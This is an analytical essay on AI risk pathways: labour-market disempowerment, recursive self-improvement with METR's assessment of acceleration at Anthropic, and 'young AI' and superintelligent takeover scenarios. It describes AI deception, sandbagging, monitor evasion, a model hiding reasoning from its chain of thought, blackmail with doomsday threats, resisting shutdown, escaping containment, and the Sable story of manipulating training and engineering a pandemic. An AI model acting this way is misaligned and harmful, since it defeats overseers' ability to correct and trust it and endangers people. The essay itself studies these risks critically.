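In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025.

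Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others, so about half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing many more. The losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Base pay changed little, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

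Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology companies or allow for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the differences began before people used generative AI widely. The gap is larger in the payroll records than in national surveys.

Canadian figures give less reason to blame AI. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* describes a Statistics Canada study comparing the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the jobs where it could replace people.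 Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, so the fall may be due to companies hiring too many people during the pandemic.

The Bank of Canada found a pattern closer to the American one. Since 2019, unemployed people have found it harder to get work in highly exposed occupations, but workers have lost or left their jobs at about the same rate in exposed and less exposed occupations.

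Even if AI caused the whole American gap, this would be very far from gradual disempowerment. Employers still need experienced workers, and governments still need the taxes those workers pay. Better evidence would be a long fall in labour's share of the economy, followed by governments that relied on AI for revenue and became less responsive to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

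The fall in hiring could still lead to more automation later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had grown among experienced workers in jobs that rely on skills learned through practice. If companies hire fewer beginners, fewer people will acquire those skills, and companies will have another reason to automate.

### Can owners and voters keep control?

People would still have legal rights after AI took over their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people could vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could also own shares in AI companies and have their own AI systems invest for them.

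Davidson, who co-wrote the study of coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the most convincing versions of the scenario require either misaligned AI or a concentration of power among a few people. He therefore doubts that gradual disempowerment is an important risk in its own right. His argument is strong for owners, since a shareholder with a loyal and expert AI has little reason to give up control. It is much less reassuring for people who own nothing, because they would lose their influence whether power went to AI or to a few billionaires.

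Legal control can also become a formality. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. The monarchy shows that a legal title can outlast the power behind it. It is poor evidence that rulers will fail to notice the loss, because, as critics point out, British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and beheaded Charles I. A better test than legal rights alone, proposed by Sienicki and Sienicki, is whether people can in practice change what AI is for, challenge its decisions and revise the rules for its use.

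Property would be less secure too. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but if AI did all the work, almost everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may have nothing to live on if he loses his pension. They would depend on the state to protect what they owned.

Guive Assadi proposes a different protection in *The case for AI property rights*. If AIs could own property, he argues, they would have a reason to preserve the legal system, because an AI that helped to rob people might be robbed next. AI property rights could make violent theft less likely, but they could also speed up a peaceful loss of human influence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons, do most of the work, and eventually outnumber people as customers and voters, leaving people a powerless minority.

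### Can people use AI to defend themselves?

AI could also help people see what was happening. A citizen with an expert AI adviser could read a thousand-page bill in an afternoon, find the clause that weakens elections and organise a campaign against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would still push people to give up control. A company director might know that handing decisions to AI was bad for humanity, but do it anyway because a rival already had. Good advice does not solve this problem unless it also helps companies and countries reach enforceable agreements.

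The advisers would also have to be trustworthy. In Christiano's scenario, investors try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. An honest AI would be a defence against gradual disempowerment, while an AI that mainly tried to please its user could make the loss of power harder to notice.

Jedlička thinks people would resist long before they lost all their power. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. People might therefore lose power in some places but not others.

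Judging by history, some people would probably resist, but resistance does not always work. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, whereas the writers had more leverage because the studios still needed them. People are therefore most likely to win lasting protections while a strike can still hurt an employer and soldiers can still refuse an order. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* likewise urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

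### Would it be a catastrophe?

People and civilisation could both survive disempowerment, so it is not by itself a global catastrophe in the strict sense. Some writers think a peaceful decline in human power could be good if AI systems had valuable lives or governed better than people do. Many people already have almost no influence over world events and still live happily.

Kulveit and colleagues consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe even if people remain comfortable, because humanity would have lost the ability to choose its future. They also think it could lead to extinction if AI systems outbid people for the resources humans need to survive.

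Losing this power would not necessarily lead to human extinction. Keeping eight billion people alive might cost a tiny part of a much larger economy, and a state or an AI that cared about them even slightly might be willing to pay. But people would depend on that goodwill lasting indefinitely. If a later government cut their food supply to make room for data centres, people could not strike, withhold taxes or count on soldiers to take their side.

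## AI slightly above human level that improves itself

AI could take over AI research. A company that replaced its AI researchers with AI would have better researchers every time it finished a new model, whereas a railway that replaced its drivers with software would run much the same trains as before. This process, in which each AI helps create a successor that is better at AI research, is called recursive self-improvement.

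Many writers treat self-improvement at this level as the threshold that makes all the later ones reachable. An AI that lacked some ability a catastrophe requires, such as designing weapons or deceiving officials, might build a successor that had it. At first it would need only to be good at AI research, so its other weaknesses would protect people only for a while.

### Good's argument and its modern version

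In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", which surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, could design a better machine, since designing machines is one of those activities. The better machine could then design a still better one, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion might not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and research may run short of something other than intelligence.

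Modern versions usually start from a weaker machine than Good's. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe the "Singularity Hypothesis", which holds that human-level AI will lead to rapid further progress and end in systems far more capable than any person. The AI might not even have to be at human level in everything, as long as it was good at improving AI.

People also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists point out that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require AI to do all the research or progress to keep speeding up. Under the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement began when programmers first used a chatbot to fix their training code.

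An AI might not want to improve itself. Bales and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor and may therefore see self-improvement as dangerous. This gives an escaped AI a good reason to hesitate, but it matters less inside an AI company, where people will order the development of a better model whether or not the current one wants a successor.

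### When progress speeds up and when it slows

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research. Progress then speeds up if doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles the quality of the software, and slows down if the quality less than doubles.

We can see why by dividing the research into rounds, each ending when the total effort since the beginning has doubled. Each round takes twice as much effort as the one before. If the software becomes 2.5 times as good in one round, the AI finishes the next in 2/2.5, or 80 per cent, of the time. If it becomes only 1.5 times as good, the next round takes 2/1.5 times as long, or a third longer.

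| Gain in software quality per round | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second round | 9.6 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Fifth round | 4.9 months | 12 months | 38 months |
| All five rounds | 40 months | 60 months | 116 months |
| Software quality after five rounds | 98 times | 32 times | 7.6 times |

With a gain of 2.5 times per round, the rounds shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into five years. No real machine can become infinitely good, so the gain would eventually have to shrink. The calculation can be used to show that progress is speeding up, but not to predict where it will stop.

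Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, which also applies while people do part of the research. They ask what happens if algorithms, the methods a company uses to train and run its AI, become 1 per cent more efficient while the number of researchers and computers stays the same. If new improvements then arrive more than 1 per cent faster, progress will keep speeding up without any outside help. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and it requires:

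effect of past discoveries + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1 per cent change in its cause. Suppose past discoveries contribute 0.4, the effect of algorithms on ability is 0.8, and the effect of ability on research is 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is below 1, so progress slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the effect of ability on research rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and progress speeds up. The company's progress could therefore start to speed up while people still did some of the work.

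Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of where AI stood in September 2026. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow fourfold at 15 per cent a point and about 2.4-fold at 9 per cent. They concluded that the feedback was still too weak but getting stronger. The 9 per cent depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are unreliable, so the true figure could be above or below 15 per cent.

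### Diminishing returns and limited computing power

The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the main critics of the argument, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and that a shortage of one input can slow progress even when the others are plentiful. He adds that vast increases in computing power have brought only modest gains at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

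Computer chips are the usual example of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the historical rate of improvement took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, a roughly millionfold increase. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the workforce could have grown far more than 18-fold. Diminishing returns therefore stop an acceleration only if the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows. But the example is not a complete answer to Thorstad, because chip companies also needed ever more expensive factories.

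AI may also be taking the easiest improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up when it arrives and slows again once those branches are bare. A company that extrapolated from its first month with such an agent would then overestimate its progress in the second. A taller robot would speed up the harvest again, so whether progress stays fast depends largely on whether better models arrive before the easy improvements run out.

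Limited computing power is probably the most serious obstacle, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Suppose a laboratory has enough computers for 1,000 experiments a month, and 2 per cent of them lead to an improvement. An AI that produced a million ideas a month could still test only 1,000 of them. If it chose better ones and 6 per cent succeeded, progress would triple, but even a perfect choice would bring only a 50-fold gain. An AI could also find ways to make each experiment use less computing power, for example by making it smaller. That works if small experiments predict what will happen in large models, which they do not always do.

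In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily a laboratory can replace computing power with more thinking. One version of their model suggested that this is easy, but another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, suggested that it is barely possible. The study gives little support to either side because these results conflict and the data cover only four companies.

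Progress could also stall for lack of good training data, or because AI lacks judgement about which problems are worth studying and people have to supply it. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could improve rapidly at AI research but much more slowly at everything else. A model could become brilliant at shortening training runs but stay mediocre at negotiating with a government. AI would then cross fewer of the later thresholds through self-improvement than Good expected. The METR note concludes that the evidence for any of these obstacles is not overwhelming, and that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

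### The speed of AI research in late 2026

The best evidence on real acceleration comes from METR, which published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

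The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes several unreleased Anthropic models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range for the overall speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times, and its guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

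Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR saw only early signs that AI working alone would soon matter more. Staff estimates were far higher than METR's: in informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used the amount of code Anthropic's contributors added per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the code was as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Model development could easily speed up by less than that, because a researcher who writes code faster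 may still have to wait for a free computer.

METR had good reasons for caution. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and that earlier progress may have looked slower than it was. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause. It also saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of the obstacles several times during the work.

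Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is reasonable, but it also suited a company that had competitors and was about to sell shares.

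The doubling does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic may also have had more researchers and more computers for experiments than before. To meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition, progress would have to keep speeding up even if both stopped growing. No company has stopped adding researchers and computers to test this, and few would want to.

METR's finding about training computing power bears on whether the speed-up can continue. If the speed-up had come from ever larger training runs, it could have continued only as fast as companies could build data centres. A speed-up that comes mostly from using AI in research has no such direct limit. But a shortage of computers could still hold back the search for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have historically depended on growing computing power, and that a lack of electricity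 or money may slow that growth.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That is a bold forecast to base on one year of data from one company. But it also reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so informed people have recently underestimated the acceleration.

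### Developers' thresholds for self-improvement

Developers treat self-improvement as a separate danger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people may be more likely to lose control of AI that can build its own successors, and that securing and monitoring such systems would be much more important.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it, according to thezvi. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under the policy, according to ETV Bharat.

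Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can do AI research without people, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Astra below "High" for self-improvement, although it reached "Critical" for hacking. In one test, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 78 per cent, which was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" ability. Astra also did better than Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip. OpenAI notes that this result does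 not show that Astra could plan and run the training of a leading model.

Even if Cotra is right, this does not show that Anthropic's models are better at research than OpenAI's, because the two companies measure different things. OpenAI's rating mainly reflects what one model can do in tests, while Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of the whole company. A test of independent research can miss acceleration from thousands of people working with AI assistants. METR (2026) made a similar objection in May, criticising Anthropic for overlooking the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. After its autumn visit, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

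### Young AI

Turchin and Denkenberger describe a "young AI" that is slightly above human level and already improving itself. It can plan against people but is not yet safe from them. It also has little time, because its owners may switch it off or a rival may overtake it.

If such an AI escaped from its developer, people could search for it, shut down the internet, cut off the electricity or, in Turchin and Denkenberger's most extreme example, launch nuclear strikes. The developer would probably still have the AI's code, so it could start a second copy to pursue the first. Meanwhile, other companies might complete their own AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger think the escaped AI would hide, improve itself and gather robots and other resources. They also think building military power might be useful to it whatever its final goal.

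Good and bad goals would be hard to tell apart at this stage because some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could use money to hire assistants and buy computing power. An AI that aims to make paperclips and one that aims to cure every disease would both fail if someone switched them off. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect the two to behave in almost the same way until they are safe from this. The benevolent one might choose a less harmful route to power, but only if this did not endanger its final success.

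This goes too far if an AI's goals include limits on how it may act. An AI that cared about obeying people, or about never deceiving them, would let its owners switch it off even if that left a disease uncured. Bales and colleagues also report Ben Goertzel's objection that what matters is the goals future AIs will actually have, not the whole range of possible goals. Companies train their models to accept correction. If this training works, a good young AI would look very different from a bad one, but the two would look the same if the training only teaches models to appear obedient.

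### Provoked war, blackmail and other crude means

Turchin and Denkenberger expect a young AI to use simple and brutal methods, because it has neither the time nor the ability to find better ones. It might provoke a nuclear war, make a fairly simple biological weapon or release a computer virus that takes over robots. By contrast, an AI advanced enough to build microscopic machines could probably take over the world without killing anyone. An AI could therefore become less deadly as it became more capable, at least during the takeover.

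Such an AI's motive for causing a catastrophe would be to stop its enemies. If a catastrophe closed every AI laboratory, no rival AI could appear, and if everyone died, nobody could switch the AI off. Turchin and Denkenberger add that a young AI might understand people so poorly that it killed them to make the world easier to predict.

An AI that can only give advice might also do harm. Turchin and Denkenberger take an example from the novelist Stanisław Lem, in which people ask an AI to stop population growth. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Together they activate a dangerous pair of genes, but each is harmless alone, so an inspector who checked one product at a time would not notice the danger. The AI found an efficient way to do what people asked, without intending to hurt anyone.

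A young AI might also use blackmail. It could build something like the "doomsday machine" described by the strategist Herman Kahn, which could destroy humanity, and demand power in return for not using it. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that even a benevolent AI might do this, even with a 99 per cent chance that the threat would fail and the AI would have to carry it out. If extinction counts as zero, that gamble is worthwhile only if the AI values victory more than 100 times as highly as the future it would get without blackmail. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people might value victory that highly, but one that placed a sensible upper limit on how good any future could be would not.

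The weakness of all these scenarios is that the AI would destroy things it needed. Nuclear war would wreck power stations and chip factories, and an AI that was not yet self-sufficient would not last much longer than the people it killed. For the same reason, the people it threatened might not believe that it would destroy humanity. Turchin and Denkenberger recognise that a young AI may need some people and suggest it might enslave them, but it would have to control them while everyone else tried to shut it down. An AI that mainly feared its rivals could instead hack into their laboratories and sabotage their models. This would be much less risky, and hacking is one of AI's most advanced skills.

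Turchin and Denkenberger also give a reason to think that a successful young AI would never run away. An AI that cooperates with its owners need not use resources to hide and fight, so it should improve faster than one that has escaped. It could remain helpful until it was superintelligent and controlled a large infrastructure, and only then turn against people. If so, crude attacks would come mostly from AIs that were losing the race or expected their owners to discover them.

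### The treacherous turn

Bostrom calls this late betrayal the treacherous turn. An AI with hostile goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off or retrain it. It stops behaving well once it is strong enough to win. The change need not come from a new goal or fault in the AI, since good behaviour was its best strategy until then.

The treacherous turn is alarming because it makes good behaviour poor evidence of good goals. Suppose one in ten AIs at this level is secretly hostile, and the rest pass every safety test. If hostile AIs always recognised a test and passed it, an AI that passed would still have a one-in-ten chance of being hostile. But if hostile AIs failed half the time, passing one test would lower the chance to about one in 19, and passing five independent tests would lower it to about one in 290. So a treacherous turn requires an AI good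 enough at deception to pass nearly every test. An AI only slightly above human level might not be that good, especially if its examiners could read its reasoning.

Examiners are finding that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to do badly in an evaluation on purpose, it did so without detection. When they told it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors. Because Astra was following instructions, these results show that it can do these things but not that it would do them unprompted.

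In a simulation that used more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The natural explanation is that Astra is better aligned, as OpenAI believes, but a model that is better at avoiding monitors could also receive fewer flags. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's ability to recognise tests limits what can be concluded from the results, and says that auditors need methods that do not depend on the model's written reasoning.

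### A race with seven days between teams

How much time a young AI has to gain a decisive lead depends partly on how close its rivals are. In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger estimated that about 100 teams were trying to build AGI and that all would succeed within two years of one another, at an even rate, or about one team every seven days. Seven days might be too short for the first AI to test new versions of itself and gain a decisive lead. If so, several AIs would improve themselves at once, and the result would be "highly chaotic".

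The arithmetic is right if the teams succeed at regular intervals. Turchin and Denkenberger call seven days the median gap, but if the timing were random, seven days would be the average. The median would be about five days, because a few long gaps would raise the average. The leader would be more than a month ahead less than 2 per cent of the time.

The assumption that teams finish at an even rate is questionable. In most races, a few competitors finish early and the majority finish in the middle. If the 100 teams' finishing times followed a bell curve with the same two-year spread, the winner would be about seven weeks ahead of the next team on average.

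Turchin and Denkenberger's number of teams has also turned out to be much too high. Only a handful of companies were close to the front in 2026. If five teams were spread over two years, the gaps would average six months. This makes a single winner more plausible than their estimate suggests. A lead also matters more when research is fast. At twice the old pace, a six-month lead is worth a year of earlier progress.

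There may also be no single day on which a team succeeds, although the estimate assumes one. METR found a gradual acceleration in which people and AI worked together. Anthropic did not go from ordinary research to self-improvement overnight, and its rivals would have found it hard to tell when to become concerned.

Turchin and Denkenberger expected the first team to provoke the others into launching early, which would shorten the gaps further. But in September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed. A company gives up very little by supporting a slowdown until it has to delay a model, and METR found that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was still speeding up in October.

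### Whether the risk peaks at this stage

Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that the risk from AI will be greatest after the first self-improving AI appears and before one or more AIs gain global power. This is plausible because AI in that period is strong enough to do enormous damage but still has enemies, while an AI that has already won has less reason to start a war. However, they leave the relative probability of each risk to future work, so their estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation.

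The claim that the period of self-improvement is the most dangerous is most convincing when it refers to risk per year. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe is 10 per cent during two years of self-improvement and 20 per cent over the following century. The annual risk would be more than 20 times as high during self-improvement, but the total risk would be twice as high over the following century. Annual risk would matter most to a government deciding what to do this year, while total risk would matter more to someone who wanted to know how humanity was most likely to end.

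Turchin and Denkenberger's reason for expecting a later decline is also incomplete. They say that an AI which already runs the world is unlikely to halt, but halting is only one of the dangers they list for that stage. The paperclip maximiser also belongs to that stage, and it kills everyone after it has taken control. In that scenario, people lose their last chance to prevent the catastrophe in the early period but die later. The claim is therefore stronger if it is about when the outcome is decided rather than when people die.

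It is also unclear when the dangerous period begins. Turchin and Denkenberger say that an AI in the earliest stage of self-improvement will probably have help from its human creators, which fairly describes what METR found at Anthropic. On that reading, the period had begun by October 2026, although the AI there was mostly an assistant and was not fighting for its survival. If the period lasts for years instead of weeks, it will also include many chances for accidents, attacks by people and coups, so the risk could peak then even if no young AI turns against its makers.

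## Takeover by superhuman AI

A superhuman AI could perhaps take over the world before anyone knew it was trying, whereas a young AI might have to fight for its survival. It would need neither human allies nor the millions of copies that human-level AIs would rely on. Only at this level could one system take over alone. A weaker AI that tried would almost certainly lose, because people outnumber it and already control the power stations, factories and armies.

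To take over, the AI would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Barrett and Baum, 2016, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*). Even a very large lead may not be enough. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

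### Thinking faster, in greater numbers and better

Bostrom describes three ways an AI could outthink people. If mathematicians had failed to prove a theorem, a faster AI could do a century of one mathematician's work on it in a day. Many AIs could try ten thousand approaches at once. An AI that thought better could find an approach that none of the others would have tried.

People would have different defences against an AI's speed, numbers and better thinking. A fast AI still has to wait for concrete to set and cells to grow. A large population of AIs needs data centres, which people can find and switch off. Better thinking is the hardest to defend against, because people can't prepare for a plan they can't imagine, just as a medieval garrison couldn't have prepared for aircraft.

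*Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take over.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
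| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | Earning the money to pay for everything else |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could beat any human hacker would not have a hacking superpower if the world's security companies, using their own AI, could together keep it out.

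The AI might not need all six capabilities at the start, since it could gain the others through self-improvement. Bostrom's account of a takeover ends with a treacherous turn, in which the AI carries out its plan openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove any opposition.

Some of these powers work only while people cooperate. Readers who discussed the chapter imagined an AI that acquired much of the world's wealth by trading shares. One of them replied that people would close the stock markets before they let a single trader become so dominant. An AI that controlled weapons would not depend on such cooperation.

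### Six conditions for a catastrophe

Barrett and Baum turned the argument into a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power station might fail. Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe to happen:

1. Recursive self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. People build a "seed AI" that can start the process.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
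4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its goals.

Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they consider many of them too uncertain. In their model, a catastrophe requires all six conditions to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 26 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be below 2 per cent.

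Further down the tree, many conditions can come about in several ways. For example, an attempt to give the AI safe goals can fail because nobody really tries, the theory is wrong, there is a programming error, an enemy interferes, or for some other reason. Each of these five can happen before or during self-improvement, which makes ten ways to fail. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 65 per cent. People will therefore tend to find a catastrophe unlikely if they list only the steps it requires, and likely if they list only the ways safety can fail.

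Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about when containment fails. They first write that it fails if people cannot limit the AI's self-improvement or cannot confine the resulting superintelligence. In the next sentence, they write that both must be true. Only the second version makes sense, because people would not have to confine an AI that never became superintelligent, and a superintelligence they could confine would not gain the advantage.

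Critics have objected to every condition. Barrett and Baum cite Bringsjord and colleagues, who doubted in 2012 that people could ever build human-level AI, or that such an AI could build a better one. Progress since then has badly weakened the first doubt. The second is unresolved because nobody knows where self-improvement would level off.

People could also decide not to build a seed AI. Barrett and Baum suggest review boards like those that examine risky biomedical research in the United States. But a national board could not stop a foreign project and might not find a secret one. Delay also carries a risk. Some researchers expect an AI built earlier, on weaker computers, to improve more slowly and be easier to contain, although its makers would have less time to work out how to make it safe.

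The conditions about goals are the most contested. Some researchers want a mathematical proof that the AI's goals will stay the same as it improves itself. Others would rather train it as it grows, somewhat as parents bring up a child, but this works only if it grows slowly. Yudkowsky objects that any method must work the first time on an AI strong enough to take over, although people can test it only on weaker ones. Engineers cannot test a full-size dam to destruction either, and most dams hold, but an AI, unlike a dam, might behave better while people are watching it.

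An AI might instead correct its own goals, if intelligent minds tend to become cooperative. Cooperation benefits equals who will meet again, but it would benefit an AI with a decisive advantage much less, because people would have little left to offer it or threaten it with. The researcher Steve Omohundro argues that almost any simple goal could then be dangerous, even playing chess well, because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to lead to the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off.

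Containment could succeed if other AIs monitored the superintelligence, or if AI progress was slow enough for people to keep up. Barrett and Baum also consider enhancing human brains, but say the technology may not be ready in time. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to escape by persuading its guards, pretending to malfunction, or using a channel its designers had overlooked. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were far less capable than a superintelligence.

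The model defines containment as anything that stops an AI from gaining the advantage, so if containment fails, the AI has by definition gained it. This excludes the possibility that an AI escapes but fails to gain the advantage, even though the step from escape to advantage is the one sceptics dispute most.

On the last condition, Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive advantage. This is almost true by definition, but an AI might be unsure that it had the advantage, which would give it a reason for caution. Barrett and Baum also assume that losing control of the future is not in itself a catastrophe. A superintelligence that took over and treated everyone well would therefore not count as a catastrophe in their model, although it would have disempowered people.

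### Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose control of a superhuman AI by default. The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, a model made by a fictional company, Galvanic. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the book with a video version and quotes many of its details.

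Sable can remember what it learns, and it reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. It gets better the more chips it runs on, because its parts share their memories like a single mind. Galvanic sets it to work on hard mathematics problems for 16 hours on 200,000 chips. At a hundred thoughts a second on each chip, it has more than a trillion thoughts. If each were worth one word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all.

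During those hours, Sable develops a new way of thinking. Galvanic's safeguard against escape worked on earlier models, but it doesn't detect these new thoughts. Sable could now prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but doesn't, because the proof would attract attention. Instead, it solves a few easier problems, thinking in a way that will make Galvanic's next round of training reinforce the thoughts Sable wants to keep.

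Copies of Sable later break into Galvanic and replace a smaller model with a version that Sable prefers. Sable also builds an obedient specialist in biomedicine. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, this leads to an engineered disease that causes cancer, spreads in several waves and targets AI researchers first. The survivors need AI to find treatments and robots to replace dead workers, so the disaster forces them to hand over more power.

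To do all this, Sable has to deceive its examiners, influence its own training, hack into its maker's systems and master biology. It also has to survive until robots can replace people. Of these skills, today's models are strong only at hacking, though some can deceive monitors when testers tell them to. AI in Context's version of Sable is closer to today's language models, with many separate copies that reason in words. AI in Context suggests that a dangerous AI might not require a major breakthrough in design. Its version of the takeover relies partly on the number of copies, so it may be possible at a lower level of intelligence.

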